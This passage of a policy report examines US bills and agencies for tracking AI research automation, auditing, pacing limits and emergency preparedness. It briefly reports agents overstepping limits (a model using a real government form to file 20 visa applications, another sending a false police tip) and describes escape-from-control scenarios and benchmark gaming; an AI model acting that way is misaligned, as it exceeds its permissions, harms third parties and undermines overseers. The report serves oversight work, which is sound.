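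Government evaluators can compare results from several companies and use classified intelligence, and a company cannot replace them with a more agreeable firm. Their work would also build the government's own expertise, as Whittlestone and Clark wanted in 2021. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials would mostly read what a verifier chose to report. They could request the supporting material, but would need enough expertise to know what was missing.

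The July bill also gives verifiers a reason to be too cautious. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company ignored. The safest report for the verifier would therefore list every conceivable weakness, and officials might have trouble finding the important ones.

Government evaluators would be better for following progress, because that requires comparing companies and noticing changes over time. But Congress would have to fund enough of them. Until then, it could let a few CAISI staff join the private verifiers' inspections, where the staff would learn how the companies work and could check whether different verifiers were applying similar standards.

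### Reports at release or throughout development

A release is a convenient time for a report because the model is nearly finished, everyone can agree on the date, and officials can compare its test results with those of earlier models. But Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a system that only blocks dangerous releases misses other dangers. For example, thieves could steal a company's research methods before it releases anything. Checks at release may also come too late.

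The bills would apply differently to the hypothetical laboratory whose internal model, A, takes over most of its research in January and builds a second model, B, for release in September. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test A before the laboratory began using it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to cover A in its next quarterly summary, by about the end of March, and a verifier at a very large developer might see A sooner. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would apply only to B, because the laboratory does not plan to release A.

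Testing before internal use could slow companies down considerably. METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation. If a company started using a new version of its internal model every two weeks, testing each version first would take between half and all of the time before the next one. To avoid this delay, companies might avoid calling a model "deployed", for instance by describing months of daily use as an experiment.

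Inspectors could instead do a full evaluation before a new model's first use in research, and repeat it only after a large increase in training compute or test scores. They would still need access to the versions in between to run quick tests and notice such an increase. Results from unfinished models are less comparable than results at release, because post-training can change a model's abilities sharply, but they would give officials more time to prepare.

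None of these powers would give officials notice before training began. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register before developing a frontier model, but the registration would identify the company and its owners, not its planned training runs. Officials would get less advance notice of training than under the abandoned 2024 reporting rule.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

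The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

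A limit on growth requires much better measurement than a limit on any single model. Suppose the time horizon of a company's best model is 20 hours, and the law allows it to double every six months. After three months, the limit is about 28 hours. If the company keeps improving at METR's latest rate, its horizon will be about 36 hours. But if the test could be off by 25%, the true figure could be from 27 to 45 hours, so officials could not be sure that the company had broken the rule. METR's uncertainty about recent models has been much larger than 25%.

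After a year, the limit would be 80 hours and the company's horizon would be about 200 hours, two and a half times what the law allowed. The violation would be obvious by then. With monthly tests, officials could detect it earlier because random errors would partly cancel out.

Testing only finished models would not be enough either, because companies improve their models in steps. A company that finishes one model in January and the next in July would appear to make no progress for six months and then to more than triple its models' time horizon at once. Officials would have to monitor the second model during training, when the company could still change its plans. They would also need to choose the tests and supporting tools themselves, since a company near its limit would benefit from a low score.

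Limits on inputs are easier to check. Dean and Larsen suggest capping the share of compute that companies devote to improving capabilities, and their proposal for auditing a company's chips would support such a cap. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, and they think even this would probably be too little. If a company used 64% of its million chips to improve capabilities, a 15% cap would reduce that number from 640,000 to 150,000. But if the company then grew to four million chips, 15% would be 600,000, so CAISI would have to measure the total as well as the share.

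Governments also need continuous records to monitor human oversight. A company could change a setting so that its agents no longer need human approval for their experiments, and an inspector who visited twice a year might not notice for months.

Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing AI would mean in practice or how a government would enforce it. He thinks policymakers will probably try it anyway, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody develops a better one first. The SAFE draft partly avoids this problem by leaving the details to CAISI, which could start by requiring monthly measurements without setting a limit, then use the first results to decide which measurements were reliable enough to enforce. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

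### What the companies propose

OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, calls for model evaluations, transparency reports and audits. It also relies on metrics for recursive self-improvement, which could give the government information about research progress that the July FRONTIER Act does not specifically require. But until those metrics exist, the reports might contain little more than companies already publish.

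Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, when Politico obtained a copy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its frontier models. If they found a specified imminent risk, such as a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The government could then block the model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

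The government might get such a warning later than under the FRONTIER Act, whose 72 hours start when a verifier recognises an imminent danger. Anthropic's 72 hours would start only when the evaluator had finished the assessment. An evaluator that found the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait more than five weeks to report it. Officials would also learn little from warnings about imminent danger about models that are improving quickly but are not yet that dangerous.

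Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Anthropic's chief executive went further at the end of November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for new legislation. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. To enforce such a rule, officials would have to know when a company finished each model and when it began using that model for research. The rule could therefore give them early notice of internal models, which FRONTIER does not,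 even if they thought the wait was too short.

### Trade secrets and smaller companies

Companies worry that detailed reports could reveal how they train their models. The July FRONTIER Act lets companies redact the public versions of these reports and impose security rules on outside auditors, who might have to read documents on the company's premises without taking notes. This is a good way to protect companies during inspections, because the most sensitive material can stay on site.

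The protection is weaker for reports sent to officials. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, so as many as 50 more offices might hold copies. The bill's exemption from public-records law covers only material from the verification system. To withhold the other reports, the government would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information, and a company might have to argue in court that it applied. Congress could easily extend the bill's exemption to these reports.

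Because a small company might struggle to pay for audits and lawyers, the July text requires only release and incident reports from developers below the revenue and spending limits. The June draft was more lenient and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

But the limits for large developers create a loophole, because a company has to exceed both. A start-up that spent $5 billion on AI research but had no product to sell would not count as a large developer. It would not have to report on its internal use of models, even though it could be the company most focused on building superintelligence. Congress could close the loophole by requiring companies to exceed only one limit, which would not affect firms that were small by both measures.

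### Paying the auditors and staffing the office

A verifier that depends on a company for its income may hesitate to criticise it. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis because the banks whose securities they rated paid for the ratings. The market for AI verification could be even more concentrated. If six companies qualified as very large developers and three verifiers shared the work equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income.

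Anthropic's draft requires only that evaluators' pay not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny. This doesn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year. The July FRONTIER Act goes further and would require verifiers to disclose their funding, show that they are independent of the industry and send their findings directly to officials. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent. On Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions".

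The bill nevertheless protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits, which removes one reason for them to be careful. A safer design would have the Under Secretary assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a common fund that every large developer contributes to. Verifiers could then criticise a company without risking their next contract.

The new office might also lack the staff to use the information it received. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks and verifiers, decide which changes to a model require new reports, and set up secure systems for receiving them. The office would then have to review every report from a developer. The July text authorises no new money for this work, and registration fees would cover only the cost of the register. Combining the June draft's $100 million a year with the July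 bill's reporting duties would make more sense than either alone.

### Overriding state laws

The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. This override has no end date, unlike the three-year one in the June draft. Supporters of a single federal system argue that companies should not have to follow different deadlines and definitions in each state. Reports in one format would also be easier for officials to compare.

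But the federal system could fail or start late. If the Under Secretary had too few staff or didn't want to enforce the rules, states could not require their own reports to replace the missing ones. They could sue companies for breaking the federal rules, but could not ask for information those rules left out. General consumer and nuisance laws would still apply, so the bill would probably not stop a lawsuit like California's case against OpenAI. However, such cases usually begin after something has gone wrong.

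The three December proposals would all leave stronger state laws in force. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies would have some extra paperwork, but states could correct gaps in the federal rules. Congress could reduce the paperwork by requiring states to accept a copy of the federal report for any information it already covers, so companies would only have to report the rest separately.

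## Turning information into preparation

Reports on AI progress are of little use to a government that has not decided who will read them and what those people may do next. A company's figure goes through four steps before it changes anything:

1. The company measures something, such as the time horizon of its best internal model, and reports it to an agency.
2. Analysts check the figure, compare it with other companies' figures and work out what it means.
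3. They send a warning to an official with the authority to act, who has to read it and believe it.
4. The official takes an action, ideally one that the government chose and legally prepared beforehand.

Companies keep improving their models during all four steps. Suppose a company measures its best model on 1 January, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how much the best models' time horizons would have grown by the end of each step.

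| Stage | Time since the measurement | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The company files its quarterly report | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| Analysts finish checking it | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| Officials agree on a response | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| A law passed that same day takes effect 18 months later | 24 months | about 100-fold |

An official who acts after six months is therefore dealing with systems about three times as capable, by this measure, as those in the report. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act draft is long enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, more than five months of full-time work. Even if the horizon doubled only every six months, it would still grow eightfold over 18 months.

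Officials can compensate by acting earlier. If they want to be ready for a horizon of H hours and need m months from measurement to action, they should start when the measured horizon reaches

H / 2^(m/3.6)

A ministry that needs nine months to prepare for models that can do a month's work (160 hours) should start when the models' time horizon reaches about 28 hours, almost exactly what METR measured in November 2026. If the ministry had planned its response in advance and needed only three months, it could wait until the horizon reached 90 hours and use the extra six months to collect better evidence.

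### One virus, two governments

South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases of COVID-19 within about a day of each other in January 2020. South Korea had run short of tests during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and had then changed its law so officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January, when the country had only four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to start making tests, and approved the first one about a week later.

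The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed its own test, but many of the kits it sent to state laboratories in early February were faulty. Regulators did not make it easy for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February. By mid-March South Korea, with less than a sixth of the American population, had tested several times as many people.

American officials had even rehearsed for such an event in a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. They found supply shortages and confusion about who was in charge, but had fixed few of these problems when the real pandemic began a few months later.

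Both governments knew about the virus, so better information would not have closed this gap. South Korea had already removed the legal obstacle to acting on what it knew. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because everyone knew that a new virus would require a test, but nobody is sure what a government should do if it learns that AI does most of a company's research. Rehearsals are therefore more important for AI, because they can show officials which powers and people they lack.

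### Proposals for emergency preparedness

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three scenarios to examine what the US government would miss: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

In the first scenario, a company's AI systems have already made its research two to three times as fast. The next model makes it ten times as fast, and the company lets the model do much of the research because it fears a less careful competitor. Some employees think this threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. Officials have heard of runaway AI progress but consider other threats more urgent. The scenario's starting point is no longer hypothetical, since METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the earlier rate.

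Wasil and colleagues recommend a permanent emergency preparedness unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. They also propose that the government run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, place inspectors inside companies as it does at nuclear power plants, and hold regular drills to test its emergency plans.

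Their cheapest proposal is to interview company employees regularly. Ten interviews a quarter at each of six companies would be about five a week, which a very small team could manage. An engineer might mention a powerful new internal model weeks before it appeared in a quarterly report. But employees may say little if their managers choose who attends, so officials should select the interviewees and offer them a private way to follow up.

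*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the government write contingency plans for particular AI risks so that it can change policy quickly if one of them materialises. One such plan would set out how to make testing and information-sharing compulsory if voluntary arrangements fail. The report also calls for a review after every serious incident and for regular exercises that include AI companies.

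The proposals differ on who should be in charge. Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council to coordinate the rest. CSET thinks the Department of Homeland Security should lead preparations for emergencies, because an AI failure could spread through power, banking and other sectors the department already works with. CSET also suggests that CAISI or the Commerce Department's export control bureau receive sensitive findings and pass them on.

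These roles fit together if CAISI judges how dangerous a model is and Homeland Security handles the consequences. The weak point would be the handover. Homeland Security has more than 200,000 people, so CAISI's findings need to reach a named official there who has agreed in advance to answer within hours.

### Triggers and false alarms

Wasil and colleagues also recommend "red-lines" or triggers, a form of if-then commitment that would activate a response plan. With triggers in place, officials don't have to spend weeks deciding whether the evidence is serious enough to act on.

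Dramatic changes are rare and measurements are noisy, so many alarms will be false. Suppose AI research accelerates sharply in one quarter out of 20, and a test detects 90% of these accelerations but also gives a false alarm in 10% of ordinary quarters. In 200 quarters, it would detect nine of the ten accelerations and raise 19 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be real. If officials then checked each alarm with a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 80% of the alarms it confirmed would be real.

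The first response should therefore be cheap, and officials should take costly steps only as the evidence improves. A government might adopt something like this invented plan:

| Trigger | Response agreed in advance | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A company's rate of progress appears to have doubled | CAISI repeats the measurement within two weeks | A few weeks of specialists' time |
| A different measure confirms it | The emergency unit interviews staff at the company and briefs the president's advisers and Congress | Some disruption at the company |
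| AI agents do most of the research, and staff can no longer follow it | The government uses powers that Congress has already granted to slow the work down | Possibly billions of dollars and a lost lead |

Two tests are much less informative if they share a flaw. For example, a company that had tuned its models to public benchmarks could score higher on both tests without a matching gain in capability. Officials should confirm a jump in test scores with a different kind of evidence, such as computing records or interviews.

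### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government had no such plan when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to the model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists seven officials who weighed in on the response, from the national cyber director to a presidential policy assistant, and describes a struggle for control that continued in July.

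In October, President Trump gave the problem to a single group, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are members.

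The task force must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due on 12 February 2027. At METR's rate, the best models' time horizon will more than double in those 120 days.

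The force has also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cyberattacks and the protection of essential services, biological threats and other risks from technology with both civilian and military uses, and how developers control their models and answer for what the models do. Automated AI research is not a listed topic, though the advisers could examine it as a question of control.

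The Super Intelligence Force's chairman already briefs the president, which should make it easier to get a warning read. Acting on a warning is harder because the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has to rely on other agencies' powers and on companies' cooperation. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

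The force's most practical project is a reporting system for AI companies, which Michael is designing to warn the government early of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The project followed two incidents at Anthropic, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

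Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. Companies first have to look for such incidents. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA addressed this in voluntary guidance, asking developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did.

The guidance is voluntary and covers any significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also creates channels for reporting near misses. Its scope is far broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident, and Hoefer argues that a collection of such reports could show which safeguards repeatedly fail.

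### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

Congress has given the Pentagon the job of looking further ahead. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, so its conclusions should reach people who can change military plans.

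The committee must forecast the path of advanced AI, explicitly including artificial general intelligence, and compare American progress with that of rivals. It must also propose policies for adopting such systems and keeping them under human control. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's report.

This is the closest any American body comes to a legal duty to prepare for human-level AI. But the act gives the committee no power to demand information from AI companies. The Pentagon is also a customer of those companies, so it may pay more attention to military uses than to how fast the companies are automating their research. The committee closes at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it. Sharing CAISI's measurements with the committee would take almost no effort and would give its forecasts a firmer basis.

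### Staff, pay and budgets

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $500,000 each, including computing and overheads, this budget would pay for 20 specialists. Watching five companies as closely as METR watched Anthropic would take about a dozen of them, leaving about eight to test models for every other risk and evaluate foreign models.

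The agency has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

Pay makes recruitment harder. In 2025, an ordinary federal employee could earn at most $195,200 in salary and $250,600 in total pay including bonuses, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is more than $500,000. Experts who join the government may also have to sell their shares in technology companies.

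Britain has done better with similar salaries. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised research posts at up to £145,000, roughly the limit for ordinary US federal salaries. Its larger budget and stable leadership probably explain much of the difference. Congress could therefore improve CAISI considerably without changing federal pay scales.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants Congress to establish CAISI in law and increase its funding. It also proposes a reserve of technical experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. Interest in public service seems high, since a federal programme for 1,000 technical fellows attracted 35,000 enquiries in its first month. A reservist employed by one AI company should not read a competitor's confidential reports, but could safely build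 tests and train permanent staff.

### Sharing warnings between countries

An AI system that escapes its developer's control could cause damage in countries whose governments knew nothing about it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries negotiated a convention that requires governments to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

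No such convention exists for AI, but several leaders proposed steps towards one in November 2026. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of risks and incidents. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Six countries and ten companies had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines, and the United States and China did not sign it.

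These plans focus more on incidents and risks than on the pace of progress. Governments will probably agree to share incident reports first, because a warning that an agent has escaped can help everyone and doesn't have to reveal how a company trained it. Figures on research automation show who is ahead, so a government is likely to share them only with close allies. CAISI and UK AISI already test some models together and could exchange these figures if the companies agreed.

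Rival governments also need a way to talk to each other. Wasil and colleagues recommend unofficial talks between experts and a fast channel for emergencies. Egan and colleagues want the United States to discuss incident response even with adversaries. Such talks would be most valuable before a crisis, when officials could agree on what an emergency message would contain and who would answer it.

### Dangers of a better-informed government

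Politicians may want to change or suppress an inconvenient finding. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. Critics fear the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. Both could happen, and neither would show the public whether the findings were accurate.

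Publishing summaries on fixed dates would make interference more visible, as it does for economic statistics, but would not prevent it. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, after the bureau published weak employment figures. Sending CAISI's results to the White House and the congressional committees at the same time would be a stronger protection. Joint testing with UK AISI also helps, because a second government then has its own copy of the results.

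Officials could also use what companies tell them against those companies. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic and the export controls of June 2026 have already shown developers how much the government can hurt them. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report, which describes what failed and when engineers knew, could be just as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The risk is greater because Ferguson, one of the force's leaders, chairs a commission that can take companies to court.

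The force seems to have recognised this. In October its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". By mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, they were advising agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports.

Aviation offers a more durable model. When the US aviation regulator began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, pilots did not trust it, so NASA took over the following year. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations that they report promptly. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. A similar rule for AI should exclude deliberate concealment and serious harm, or companies could report an incident just to escape the consequences.

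Collecting more information about AI companies gives hackers more to steal from the government. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email account of the US commerce secretary, whose department now houses CAISI. Stolen figures, such as the share of compute used by AI agents, would reveal a company's progress, but stolen training methods and model weights would let a thief copy its work. Agencies should therefore collect the figures routinely and examine methods and weights at the company whenever possible.

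Good information could speed up the competition it was meant to help control. A president who learned that American companies were a year from superintelligence might decide to help them get there first, and a rival government that found out might do the same for its own companies. CSET accepts that the government may want to keep new capabilities secret for a while to gain time to respond, but warns that excessive secrecy risks mistrust and misunderstanding abroad.

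Governments can more easily justify withholding details that would help a rival catch up than evidence that a company is losing control of its AI systems. A government could promise in advance to share such evidence with every other country, including its rivals, because none of them would gain from being surprised.
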